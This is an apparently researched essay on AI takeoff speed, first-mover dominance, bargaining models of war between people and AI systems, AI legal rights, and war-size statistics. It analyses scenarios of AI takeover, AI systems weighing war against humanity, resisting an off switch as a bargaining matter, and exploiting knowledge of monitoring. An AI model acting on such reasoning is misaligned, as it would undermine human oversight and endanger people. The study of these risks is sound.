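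Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, explain the process with a toy example. One AI researcher writes a paper a month, and after two papers the same computers can run two researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers because discoveries get harder to make. If the next two doublings take 6 and 18 papers, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows down. If they take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, so progress speeds up. In the example it becomes infinite after eight months, but in reality physical limits would slow it first.

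Eth and Davidson use *r* for the number of times software quality doubles when total research to date doubles. In their model, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the last, so progress accelerates only if *r* is above 1. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last if *r* is 0.7, and 37% less time if *r* is 3.

Their best guess for *r* was between 1 and 4, with high uncertainty. Chan and colleagues use central estimates of *r* from three areas of AI research. These range from 1.2 to 1.9, although in two areas the margin of error extends below 1. In their model, software efficiency initially doubles every 4.5 months. A larger research workforce is more than proportionally productive, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last. If nothing else held it back, progress would reach ten times today's pace after about 17 months.

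These models don't include rivals either, but a second company is easy to add. Suppose it reaches every stage exactly six months after the leader. When the leader fully automates its research, the leader's software is about 2.5 times as efficient as the rival's. The table shows the leader's advantage 17 months later.

| Returns to research, *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Leader's advantage in software |
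|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 135% | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 100% | 2.5 times |
| 1.4 (the average in Chan and colleagues' calculation) | 76% | About 50 times |

Even in the bottom row, the rival is only six months behind on the calendar. If the leader reaches a limit that no software can pass, its rival will get there six months later and the gap will close. The higher the limit, the larger the gap can become first. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates the distance to the limit, but its author calls the estimates "especially speculative" and accepts that the range should be much wider.

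### What could hold it back

The main dispute is about computing power for experiments. AI systems that do research need computing power to test ideas as well as to generate them. Ho and Whitfill produced the estimates of *r* that Chan and colleagues use, but in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* they also calculate that a shortage of computing power could cut the effective value to about a third. If computing power accounts for two thirds of research output and labour for the rest, doubling the number of researchers without adding computing power raises output by only 26%. Dividing the estimates of 1.2 and 1.9 by three gives 0.4 and about 0.6, both below 1, so progress would slow down.

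Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used two models to estimate how well research labour can substitute for compute, and got opposite answers. In the first, extra researchers can largely make up for a lack of compute. In the second, which accounts for frontier experiments needing more compute as AI models grow, extra researchers help little without more compute. Eth and Davidson point out that small experiments can be informative. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Nobody knows how far AI researchers could extend this method, so this evidence does not settle whether *r* would be above 1 in practice.

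Training runs can also take three months or more, although companies can keep improving a model after its main run. Tasks that only people can do might slow research too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that depend on one another. Greater efficiency lets a company run more copies of its AI, but only greater capability reduces the share of tasks that still need people.

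This could make a small difference between companies matter a great deal as they approach full automation. In the extreme case, AI does its share of the work instantly and human staff do the rest. A company whose staff still do 5% of the work can then speed up at most 20 times, while one whose staff do 1% can speed up 100 times. The second company could do research five times as fast as the first, even though its AI can do only four percentage points more of the work.

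### What widens a lead and what closes it

A company with more computers can run more AI researchers, and this advantage matters far more if software progress is accelerating. In Eth and Davidson's accelerating example, a company with twice as many computers as its rival would finish in four months instead of eight, and the rival would have completed only two doublings by then. In their slowing example, the better-equipped company would never be more than two doublings ahead.

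Secrecy has a similar effect. A company could keep its best models for its own research and stop publishing its methods. Staff who change jobs take ideas with them today, but as AI took over the research, fewer people would know anything useful to a competitor.

Published research, imitation and theft can shrink a leader's advantage. A rival that stole the leader's model could catch up in software at once, but if it had a tenth of the leader's computers, it could run only a tenth as many AI researchers. Rivals could also form a coalition. Kokotajlo doubted that they would share research easily, because much of it depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would in effect be another project that could itself gain a decisive advantage.

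Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three types of intelligence explosion*, expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country. If progress also depended on better chips and more factories, many countries and industries would share in it. A shortage of compute could therefore both slow takeoff and keep power more evenly divided.

### Whether the first to superintelligence would dominate

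*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) sorts experts' published statements into three groups. Supporters of the dominance doctrine expect that whoever builds superintelligence first will gain a decisive strategic advantage. They think automated research would make even a small lead grow until nobody could catch up, and that the leader could then disable its opponents' defences with little effort. Supporters of the extinction doctrine largely agree about the pace of progress but expect humans to lose control of the superintelligence. Supporters of the replacement doctrine expect AI to take over many human jobs without allowing one country to overpower the rest.

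The dominance doctrine depends on more than accelerating research. A rival six months behind will still reach superintelligence six months later unless the leader uses that time to stop it. Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, where new software can be enough. A missile defence would require factories, which the leader might not have time to build.

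It is also unclear how large an advantage a project would need to become dominant. It might need a substantial share of the world's output or compute, but it might also be able to start with much less. Hitler had almost none of the world's resources in 1920, and 20 years later he controlled much of Europe.

| Model or argument | Result | Assumption that decides it |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's original argument | At least a 30% chance that one project could dominate | Research speeds up much more than leaks and spying |
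| Kokotajlo's later view | A decisive advantage is less likely when many projects contribute | No project produces a large share of all innovations |
| Davidson's 2023 model | About three years from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | The distance to cover, and how much tasks that AI can't do hold up the rest |
| Software explosion (Eth and Davidson; Chan and colleagues) | Research speeds up tenfold in about 17 months, or slows down | Whether *r* stays above 1 when compute is fixed |
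| Dominance doctrine | The first to superintelligence prevails | The leader can disable its rivals before they catch up |

If a software explosion did make one company dominant, that company would gain most of its lead late. At the rate Chan and colleagues calculate, the first doubling after full automation takes 4.5 months and the ninth takes about two weeks. Several companies could have similar AI systems for years and contain every small and medium-sized disaster in that time. One company could then pull far ahead within a few months.

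## Bargaining models and whether partial disempowerment could last

A company, country or AI system that pulls far ahead of everyone else could demand a larger share of the world's resources instead of attacking, and let the others keep the rest. If such deals usually held, people could lose only some of their power, and many outcomes between human control and extinction would be possible. Political scientists have long studied why rivals sometimes make deals and sometimes fight, and a few philosophers and lawyers now apply their models to AI.

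### The deals that beat war

War harms both sides, so if they could foresee the result, they would do better to agree on it without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, built a simple model of this idea. Two sides, A and B, have to divide a pot worth 1. If they fight, A wins the whole pot with probability *p*, and otherwise B wins it. Whoever wins, A loses an amount *a* from the fighting and B loses an amount *b*.

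A can expect *p* − *a* from a war, so it prefers any larger share. B can expect 1 − *p* − *b*, so it prefers any deal that leaves A with less than *p* + *b*. Both sides therefore do better than war under every division that gives A between

*p* − *a* and *p* + *b*.

In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the full $100. A fight is worth $30 to each on average, so both prefer any split that gives each more than $30.

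The range of possible deals is *a* + *b* wide, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement. But the range also shifts with the balance of power. If people had a 10% chance of defeating AI systems and would lose the equivalent of 8% of the pot by fighting, they would do better accepting any share above 2%. In the model, rational rivals avoid war, but the terms could be very bad for the weaker side.

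Fearon found two main reasons why rational rivals might fight anyway. They may have private information and an incentive to mislead each other about it, or they may face a commitment problem, in which both would gain from a deal but cannot trust each other to keep it. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that both problems would be unusually severe between people and AI systems of roughly human-level power.

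### Misjudging who would win

If the two people in Fearon's example are each certain of winning, neither will accept less than $80, so no split of the $100 satisfies both. More generally, the range disappears when their estimates of *p* differ by more than the combined cost of war, which is 40 percentage points here.

Goldstein gives many reasons to expect disagreements of this kind. Scores on AI tests do not show how likely either side is to win a war. People and AI systems have never fought a war, and nobody knows how well weapons designed for use against people would work against machines. Many people may also assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and so be certain that they would win.

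The two sides could try to resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know, but each has a reason not to. An AI system that proved it could shut down a power grid would also show engineers which flaw to repair. A developer that explained how it monitors its models would make the monitoring easier to evade.

Wars that start this way might stay fairly small, because fighting reveals who is stronger and the two sides can then settle. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, criticises explanations based on information partly because they often account poorly for long wars. Misjudgement is therefore a plausible source of mid-sized disasters, as long as the first battle does not destroy one side.

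A large advantage from striking first is more dangerous. Suppose A would win with probability 0.7 if it attacked first and 0.3 if it had to defend, and each side would lose the equivalent of 0.1 of the pot by fighting. A will refrain from attacking only if it gets at least 0.6 of the pot, and B only if A gets at most 0.4, so no deal can satisfy both. Fearon doubted that this problem often causes wars by itself. In 1914, European leaders apparently believed strongly in the advantage of striking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same military technology until that July. He thought such advantages mostly make other problems worse by leaving fewer deals that both sides would accept.

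### When one side is getting stronger

People can expect AI systems to become more powerful, which creates a commitment problem. Suppose there is a pot worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year. Humanity's chance of winning a war against AI systems is *p*₁ this year and *p*₂ next year, and the winner of a war this year takes both pots.

Fighting now is worth 2*p*₁ to humanity, minus the cost of the war. If humanity waits, AI systems can offer it at most the whole of this year's pot. Next year they will offer only as much as humanity could expect from fighting then, which is *p*₂ minus the cost of the war. The cost is the same on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so humanity does better to fight now if

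2*p*₁ > 1 + *p*₂, or 2*p*₁ − *p*₂ > 1.

| Humanity's chance of winning, this year and next | Value of fighting now, before costs | Most that peace can offer, before costs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, then 0.3 | 1.6 | 1.3 | War |
| 0.8, then 0.7 | 1.6 | 1.7 | Peace |
| 0.5, then 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | Peace |
| 0.2, then 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.1 | Peace |

In the first row, AI systems would gain by promising humanity a generous share next year, but nothing would make them keep the promise once they were stronger. Fearon points out that a declining power in this position fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it does not expect to be attacked.

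The other rows show how humanity could lose almost everything without a war or any other disaster. If its chance of winning a war falls by 0.1 every year and people look only one year ahead, they choose peace every time. After seven years, their chance has fallen from 0.8 to 0.1. If a war would cost them 0.08, AI systems then need to leave them only 2% of the pot to keep the peace.

People who looked further ahead might fight at the start. Suppose their chance of winning would fall from 0.8 to zero over nine years, as they knew, with a new pot each year. Fighting in the first year would be worth 9 × 0.8 = 7.2, while waiting would be worth at most 1 + 8 × 0.7 = 6.6. Smaller steps would not change their decision. If the same fall took 81 years, in steps of 0.01, fighting would be worth 64.8 and waiting at most 64.2. They would lose less each year from each step, but the loss would last for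 many more years.

Even one small shift in power can lead to war if it lasts. In Fearon's version of the model, there is a new pot to divide every year, forever. Suppose humanity's chance of winning a war falls once, from 0.8 to 0.7, and stays there. If people value each year 90% as much as the year before, they fight unless a war would cost them more than seven years' pots. If they value each year only 60% as much as the year before, they don't fight.

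Goldstein cites another paper by Fearon, which found that rational rivals may be able to avoid war by bargaining when power shifts continuously. Powell likewise emphasises large, rapid changes. But Krainin (2017), in *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power*, shows that slow but persistent shifts can also cause wars, sometimes after a delay. Gradual AI progress therefore makes this kind of war less likely only if people discount the future heavily or do not expect their power to keep declining.

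In the first year of the nine-year example, far-sighted people fight because they still have an 80% chance of winning, accepting a terrible war and a 20% chance of losing everything at once, while short-sighted people avoid the war and slowly lose nearly everything. The slow loss seems more likely in practice, because humanity does not make decisions as a single actor and the companies that could most easily shut down their AI systems also profit from them.

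Both sides could gain if the stronger one limited its own growth. Fearon notes that a rising state may avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength, and Goldstein suggests capping improvements in AI capabilities. An off switch is harder to negotiate because AI systems that agree to one immediately become weaker in every later negotiation. Goldstein compares this to a dispute over high ground such as the Golan Heights, which gives whoever holds it a military advantage.

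### Whether a war would stay limited

A war between people and AI systems could end in a settlement before either side was destroyed, and either side might fight only to get better terms. Goldstein illustrates this with a game in which each side chooses limited or total war. If both choose limited war, each gets 0.4, and if both choose total war, each gets 0.1. If only one side chooses limited war, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. With these payoffs, limited war is the better choice for a side that thinks its opponent is more than 50% likely to choose it too.

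Enemies often have to agree on limits without talking, so they rely on focal points, obvious stopping places that each expects the other to recognise. The economist Thomas Schelling's examples included coastlines and the difference between nuclear and other weapons. In the Korean War, China and the United States limited their fighting to Korea.

Goldstein thinks many focal points would be missing from a war with AI systems. AI systems may have no cities of their own to protect by sparing human ones. Any AI system might be able to fight, so there may be no AI civilians. Biological weapons would threaten only humans. Data centres may also be inside human cities, where bombing them would kill the people nearby.

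If Goldstein is right, small clashes would tend to grow into total wars, and there would be few mid-sized disasters. But AI systems depend on things they could lose, including data centres, power stations and chip factories. Goldstein revives a proposal by the physicist Leo Szilard for published price lists, which could match each human city to a computing cluster. He also suggests giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that any fighting would centre on its borders. If each side in a war included both people and AI systems, most of the old focal points would remain, because both sides would have cities.

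### Trade and legal rights as reasons for peace

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that a change in the law could make peace more attractive. At present, AI systems are property and their owners can delete them. In the paper's model of this situation, people and AI systems each decide whether to attack. If neither attacks, each side gets 3,000 units of value. If one attacks alone, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get less than they would have at peace.

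Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted might not solve the problem. Suppose people respect that right but still make AI systems work for them. AI systems will obey only if they get more than the 1,000 they would get by fighting. People will choose this arrangement only if they keep more than the 3,000 they would get by leaving AI systems alone. Both conditions can hold only if there is more than 4,000 to divide, so 5,000 is enough but 3,999 is not. People could also withdraw the right later, so AI systems might not trust it.

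Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, which corporations already have. An AI system could then design a vaccine in exchange for computing time. A court could enforce a deal of that size, but if an AI system broke a promise not to destroy humanity, nobody would be left to enforce it. If each exchange is worth 3 units to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001 units to each, slightly more than a successful surprise attack.

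The calculation leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed. But if each exchange is worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total. The value could fall because AI systems are impatient, or because they expect to need less and less from people.

Even when the two sides can trade, both may still attack. A side that expects to be attacked gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by trading. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 to each side, a side does better by trading only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to trade too. If trade is worth 10,000, a 17% chance is enough. Contract rights therefore make peace possible, but the two sides still need some trust.

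Salib and Goldstein cite evidence that trade can reduce conflict between groups of people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in neither case could one group do all the other's work at almost no cost, as advanced AI systems might.

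Bargaining matters less as power becomes very unequal. Goldstein says models of strategic conflict do not apply to people stepping on anthills, because the stronger side has almost nothing to lose. In Fearon's model, if AI systems were almost certain to win and had almost nothing to lose by fighting, they would accept only deals that gave them nearly everything in dispute. Salib and Goldstein limit their proposal to AI systems of moderate power, which face real risks in a conflict with people. A gradual takeoff could lengthen the period in which AI systems have only moderate power, but would not make it permanent.

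### What people would have to offer

Trade can continue even when one side is better at everything. If computing power is scarce, AI systems gain by concentrating on their most valuable work and buying other services from people. Economists call this comparative advantage, and Salib and Goldstein think it could keep human work valuable for much longer than many people expect.

But comparative advantage does not guarantee a wage that people can live on. Suppose an AI system can do an hour of a person's work with 10 cents' worth of computing. Then nobody has a reason to pay the person more than 10 cents for that hour. If the person needs to earn $2 an hour to cover food and shelter, they can still sell their labor but cannot live on the pay. AI systems might also have a more profitable use for the land and energy that the person needs.

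People could live on property instead of wages, as many pensioners do. AI systems might respect that property because they would need protection from one another. An older system that expected newer ones to overtake it would have a reason to support laws that protect owners who can no longer compete. Similarly, working people don't vote to seize the savings of people over 80, partly because they hope to be old themselves.

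However, AI systems could protect one another's property without protecting people's, just as the United States enforced property rights among settlers while taking land from Native Americans. AI systems could also obey the law only until they were strong enough to ignore it. Human property would be safest if AI systems could not easily change the rules for people without weakening their own protection, for example because the same courts and contracts covered both.

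### The cost of sparing people

AI systems that need nothing from people might still leave them alive. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, distinguishes three ways an AI takeover could kill people. They could die during the takeover, from rapid industrial growth afterwards, or because AI systems had killing people as a goal. He argues that keeping people alive would use only a tiny share of the resources AI systems could eventually control, so even slight concern for people might be enough to save them. He still thinks there is a substantial chance that most people would die.

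The Earth receives about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so AI systems that could collect the rest would give up very little by leaving the planet alone. They would give up more at first, when all their mines and factories were on Earth and heat or pollution from faster growth could kill people. Whether people survived might depend on whether AI systems were willing to expand more slowly for a few years.

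People could also threaten AI systems by building a rival AI. AI systems could respond by banning people from making advanced computers, which would be much less drastic than killing them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe a future in which AI systems control the Earth and people live in a kind of wildlife refuge. Once people posed no threat, the main drawback of keeping them would be that they used resources the AI systems could have used for something else.

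If keeping humans alive takes few resources, extinction is less likely, but this does little to preserve human power. AI systems could feed everyone without giving anyone a vote. Partial disempowerment, in which people keep resources and a say in decisions, requires AI systems to give up more than the resources needed for a refuge.

### Whether competition would wear away a protected zone

An arrangement that AI systems accept at first could fail later. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* argues this while granting most of what optimists hope for: a gradual takeoff, early AI systems that are somewhat kind, strong defences that contain dangerous ones, and an agreement that protects the Earth. Its guess is still that most biological humans would die within about 10 to 80 years of such a takeoff, or would have to give up their humanity to keep up.

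The argument runs as follows.

1. AI systems can copy and modify themselves easily.
2. At least one line of copies tries to take as many resources as possible.
3. The solar system eventually runs out of unclaimed resources.
4. No single authority can stop the expansion.

The systems that expand fastest end up with most of the resources. Concern for people uses resources without helping a system expand, so it becomes rarer with each generation. Eventually the most powerful systems have no reason to honour an agreement that their distant predecessors made. One reader compared humans in this future to *Homo erectus*, which had to compete with smarter relatives and died out.

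A small group could become dominant quickly. Suppose it starts with a millionth of all resources, and its resources double relative to everyone else's each year. After ten years it has about 0.1% of the total, and after twenty years about half.

By the same numbers, though, the other systems have about 99.9% of the resources for the first ten years, and could easily stop the expanding group if they agreed to. The essay's author accepts that this would solve the problem, but thinks the other systems would have to act early. Very fast AI systems could get hundreds or thousands of years of experience in a single year, and many of them might stop caring about people in that time.

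Such a change in values is not inevitable. Natural selection needs variation, and a digital system, unlike an animal, can copy itself exactly and check each copy for unwanted changes. But a system that never changes may lose to one that improves itself, so competition would still pressure it to take risks with its values.

One reader suggested that people could also survive by holding a region of space that could be defended against any attacker, even if they lost the rest of the universe, but doubted that such a defence was possible. Another reader argued that similar problems would arise even if every AI system obeyed a human, because competition would favour the most vicious owners. That reader hoped the owners would agree to enforce limits on one another and look after everyone else, which would require almost no sacrifice from them.

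These replies mostly depend on someone being able to enforce an agreement for a very long time. The essay's author acknowledges that a permanent safeguard against expanding systems would need enormous power over everyone else. A group of AI systems could provide it only by acting almost like a single ruler. Competition among many AI systems might therefore produce a compromise with people, but it might last only if the competition ended. The reader who brought up *Homo erectus* also distrusted that solution, because people who have given up all their power cannot make a ruler keep its promises.

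### Intermediate outcome or existential catastrophe

Lasting partial disempowerment can be both an intermediate outcome and an existential catastrophe. It is intermediate in the number of deaths, and perhaps in how well people live. But the usual definition of existential catastrophe includes a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, even if nobody dies.

Cappelen and colleagues use a different threshold. They count extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. They do not count a loss of control in which AI systems govern but people still run much of their own lives.

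| Lasting outcome | Usual definition | Cappelen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People keep half of all resources and a veto over major decisions | Probably not existential | Not existential |
| AI systems govern and hold 99.9% of resources, but people are rich and run their own lives | Existential, unless the AI systems' own future fulfils much of humanity's potential | Not existential |
| People live safely in a refuge but have no meaningful choices | Existential | Existential |

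The second row is the hardest to classify. Everyone in that scenario could be far richer than anyone alive today, because 0.1% of the resources in space is much more than people now have. Someone who judges the future by how well people live might call it a success, but it would be a near-total loss to someone who cares how much of the universe people could have used for their own purposes.

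## What the sizes of past wars suggest about conflict between actors armed with AI

Wars are the best-recorded harm that competing powers have done to one another. The smallest in the standard lists killed about 1,000 soldiers, while the Second World War killed more than 16 million, along with tens of millions of civilians. The continuum view holds that competition among AI systems would spread disasters across many sizes, and competition among states has done the same, as one would expect if that view is right. But one researcher used the same statistics to estimate that war has about a 1% chance of killing everyone this century, and another used them to argue that such a war is astronomically unlikely.

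Bargaining theory helps explain why wars start, but researchers know much less about why a few grow so large. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) describes this question as understudied.

### Richardson's two claims

The physicist Lewis Fry Richardson sorted the deadly conflicts of 1820 to 1945 by size. *Modeling the Self-Organized Criticality of War Size* (Cederman, 2001) gives Richardson's counts: 188 conflicts with roughly 1,000 deaths, 63 with 10,000, 24 with 100,000, five with a million, and two, the world wars, with 10 million. On average, conflicts ten times as deadly were about a third as common.

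Richardson claimed that the sizes of wars follow a power law, so there is no typical size and no gap between medium-sized wars and enormous ones. He also claimed that wars start at random, so the chance of a new war is the same every year, however long the peace has lasted.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset (2019) tested both claims with modern methods. He used the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War data set, which counts soldiers' deaths and omits wars with fewer than 1,000. He estimated the size above which a power law fits best, fitted the law to the wars above it, and generated artificial data from the fitted law to see how closely real wars should match it if it holds. The law fitted the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths well, and 78% of the artificial data sets matched it less closely than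 the real wars did. Random timing also passed its test, but by a smaller margin, with a figure of 13%.

Smaller wars do not quite fit the same law, and Clauset suspects different processes may produce them. He left out civil wars, which are about three times as common, because they have different causes and fewer become very large.

The timing of wars also looks less random for any particular pair of rivals. *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) measures the time from one conflict between two states to the next. These intervals also follow a power law, with many short gaps and a few very long ones. So wars can start at random across the world as a whole even if particular enemies fight in bursts.

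### What a power law implies

In Clauset's notation, the chance that a war kills *x* people is proportional to *x*^−α. If *m* is the size of the smallest war counted, the chance that a war kills more than *x* people is

(*x*/*m*)^−(α − 1).

If *m* is 1,000 and α is 1.6, each tenfold rise in size cuts the frequency by a factor of 10^0.6, or about four. One war in four then kills more than 10,000 people, one in 16 more than 100,000, and one in 250 more than 10 million. For wars that kill 8 billion people, roughly everyone alive, the formula gives a share of 8,000,000^−0.6, or about 0.007%.

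Seven published studies give values of α between 1.35 and 1.74, with an average of 1.6. Over that range, the chance that a war kills 8 billion people varies roughly 500-fold. The last column of the table assumes that a new war begins every 1.91 years, as in Clauset's data, or 52 per century.

| α | Fall in frequency with each tenfold rise in size | Chance that a war exceeds 10 million deaths | Chance that a war reaches 8 billion | Chance of at least one such war in a century |
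|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.35 | 2.2 times | 4% | 0.4% | 18% |
| 1.6 | 4 times | 0.4% | 0.007% | 0.4% |
| 1.74 | 5.5 times | 0.1% | 0.0008% | 0.04% |

The top row is hard to reconcile with the historical record. It implies nearly four wars with more than 10 million battle deaths among Clauset's 95, and there was only one. But most studies fit the law only to larger wars, which changes the result. Clauset's exponent is 1.53 from 7,061 deaths upwards, and 54% of his wars were that large. The chance that a war reaches 8 billion battle deaths is then

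0.54 × (8,000,000,000/7,061)^−0.53,

or about 0.03%. Moving α up or down by his margin of error, 0.07, gives anything from 0.01% to 0.09%.

People have poor intuitions about distributions like this. If the heights of Americans followed a power law with the same average as today, in Clauset's example, about 180 million of them would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who had met a few hundred of these Americans could not tell how tall the tallest was. Historians face the same problem because they have only a few hundred wars to study.

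### Other curves that fit the same wars

*War size distribution* (González-Val, 2015) pooled 447 wars from 1816 to 2007, including civil and colonial wars. A power law with an exponent of 1.74 was a plausible fit for wars with more than 9,540 deaths. However, González-Val could not reject a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of war size follows a bell curve and each tenfold rise in size cuts the frequency by a larger factor than the one before.

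The table below compares a power law with an invented log-normal curve for wars that have already killed 10,000 people. Both curves give such a war the same chance of killing more than 10 million.

| Deaths exceed | Power law, α = 1.6 | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 25% | 36% |
| 1 million | 6% | 9% |
| 10 million | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 100 million | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 0.01% |
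| 8 billion | 0.03% | 0.001% |

The two curves are fairly close over the range of war sizes seen in history, but differ about 30-fold at extinction. Neither has a gap in the middle, so both are consistent with the continuum view.

González-Val also studied how conflicts grow. If yearly deaths rise or fall by a random percentage that doesn't depend on the conflict's size, the sizes of conflicts can follow either a power law or a log-normal curve. Conflicts between 1989 and 2010 mostly grew this way, although deaths tended to grow more slowly after a deadlier year. He points out that a power law can emerge despite such slowing, so we can't tell from his growth data which curve is right.

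A power law has no upper limit, but war deaths cannot exceed the world's population. Under a power law, a war that has killed 800 million people is exactly as likely to reach 8 billion as a war that has killed 8 billion is to reach 80 billion. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) builds the population limit into its analysis of 565 conflicts from the past 2,000 years, each with more than 3,000 deaths. The tail was so heavy that the average conflict size appeared infinite, as it does for any power law with α below 2.

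To solve this problem, they stretched the scale so that a war that killed everyone would be infinitely large. A war with *y* deaths gets a new size of roughly

−*H* × ln(1 − *y*/*H*),

where *H* is the world's population, then 7.2 billion. A war with 73 million deaths, their figure for the Second World War, hardly moves. A war that killed 99% of humanity moves from 7.1 billion to 33 billion. They fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the stretched sizes and then converted the results back.

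The average became finite. For conflicts above 145,000 deaths, they found that the fitted curve gave an average of 37 million deaths, about twice the historical average of 18 million, after adjusting for population growth. The historical average is too low because it leaves out rare wars that are possible but have not happened.

Including the limit does not make near-extinction negligible. Cirillo and Taleb's fitted values imply that about 0.07% of conflicts above 145,000 deaths would kill more than 99% of humanity, compared with 0.18% for the same curve without a limit. These figures extrapolate far beyond their data, in which no conflict killed more than 19% of the world's population. Their sources for ancient wars are also poor. But when they repeatedly removed up to a tenth of the larger conflicts at random, the unadjusted average still appeared infinite in more than 99% of trials. Critics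 have complained that Cirillo and Taleb did not let other researchers examine their data.

### The odds of a war that kills everyone

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller thought that war sizes have such a long tail because wars grow through a series of decisions by people who do not want to stop fighting. According to Ohio State University's Mershon Center, he estimated that a war that has passed 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to combatants as the First World War, and about a 1% chance of being more intense than any international war of the past two centuries. Extending his curve further gives a 0.03% chance of 8 billion battle deaths.

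A researcher on great-power conflict used Braumoeller's work to estimate about a 1% chance of extinction by war this century. One critic objected that a war would be unlikely to continue after it had killed 90% of the population. The researcher and a co-author then examined the tail more closely and warned that only two of the seven studies had tried curves other than a power law, and that in both, other curves had also fitted the data. Two political scientists had argued that enormous wars are rarer than a power law implies, because public opposition grows as a war draws in more people and because no government can manage an unlimited number of fronts. The researcher and co-author were not fully convinced. They thought weak technology had probably kept 19th-century wars far below extinction, but saw no such limit in a world with nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and military AI.

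Another analyst estimated a far lower chance of extinction by war, about one in 16 trillion per year. The analyst took soldiers' deaths in each year from 1816 to 2014 as a share of world population, fitted 111 types of curve to the worst tenth of years, and used the median result of the best 100.

The choice of curve accounts for most of the disagreement. Using only a power law, the analyst got about one in 8,000 per year, almost the same as the researcher's estimate. How the results are averaged matters just as much. The mean of the 100 results is 0.13% per year, 20 billion times the median, because a few long-tailed curves dominate the mean.

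The median seems the wrong choice here. If there is a 10% chance that the power law is right, the yearly chance of extinction is at least one in 80,000 (a tenth of the power law's one in 8,000), even if every other curve gives zero. But the analyst also had a good argument against the power-law figure, which can be right only if a war that killed 10% of humanity in a year would have about a 15% chance of killing everyone.

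The researcher found this comparison persuasive and conceded that the original estimate was too high, perhaps by a factor of ten, because it gave too little weight to other curves. The researcher still thought one in trillions was much too low. About a third of the data comes from before 1900, when a war could not have spread across as many continents as the Second World War did. Clauset, who commented on a draft of the lower estimate, called such calculations fun but "not science", and said nobody should believe they are accurate in the extreme tail.

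### A model in which small changes cause large wars

In *Modeling the Size of Wars*, Cederman (2003) calls the power law "a regularity in search of a theory" and proposes a theory in the form of a computer model, which he had described in detail in his 2001 paper.

The model starts with 900 small states on a square grid. In each period, every state divides its resources among its borders and decides whether to fight. It makes an unprovoked attack only if it is roughly 2.2 times as strong as its neighbour at their shared border. The winner absorbs the loser's land and taxes it, though distant provinces bring in less. In Cederman's example, 66 states remained after 500 periods, in a rough balance of power.

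Cederman then introduced an innovation that favours attackers. Each state had a one in 1,000 chance of adopting it in each period, and states that had adopted it would attack when they were only about twice as strong as a neighbour. Usually nothing happened. But when one state conquered another, it changed the balance for the states around them, and some of those attacked too. He compares this to grains falling steadily on a sandpile, where most move only a little sand but a few set off an avalanche. He measured each war by the number of pairs of states fighting, added up over its duration. In one run the wars ranged from 1 to 881, and their sizes roughly followed a power law.

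In the model, some wars are hundreds of times larger than others, even though the technology spreads slowly and each state decides only whether to fight its neighbours. This counts against the view that gradual progress among many rivals would keep harm small.

In the model, large wars were relatively less common when the innovation was smaller. When an innovation lowered the threshold for attack by 5%, the frequency of wars fell by a factor of 5.6 for each tenfold increase in size. When it lowered the threshold by 15%, the frequency fell by a factor of only 2.6, which matches the slope that Cederman (2008) gives for real wars between 1820 and 1997. Each run of the model introduces only one innovation, however, so the results do not show whether 20 small innovations in a row would be any safer than a single large one.

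By period 10,000, only six of the 66 states were left. Most of the wars had been small, but together they had ended the independence of nearly every state. Europe similarly went from about 500 independent political units at the start of the early modern period to about 20 by the late 20th century. In both cases, a record of war deaths would show a continuum of sizes, but not that most of the original participants had permanently lost control of their own affairs.

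Cederman admits that he had to adjust many settings to make the system "simmer" without boiling over, and that it produces power laws only within a fairly narrow range. His model leaves out alliances, civil wars and new defensive technologies. A model that needs this much tuning can show that a mechanism is possible, but not that it caused real wars.

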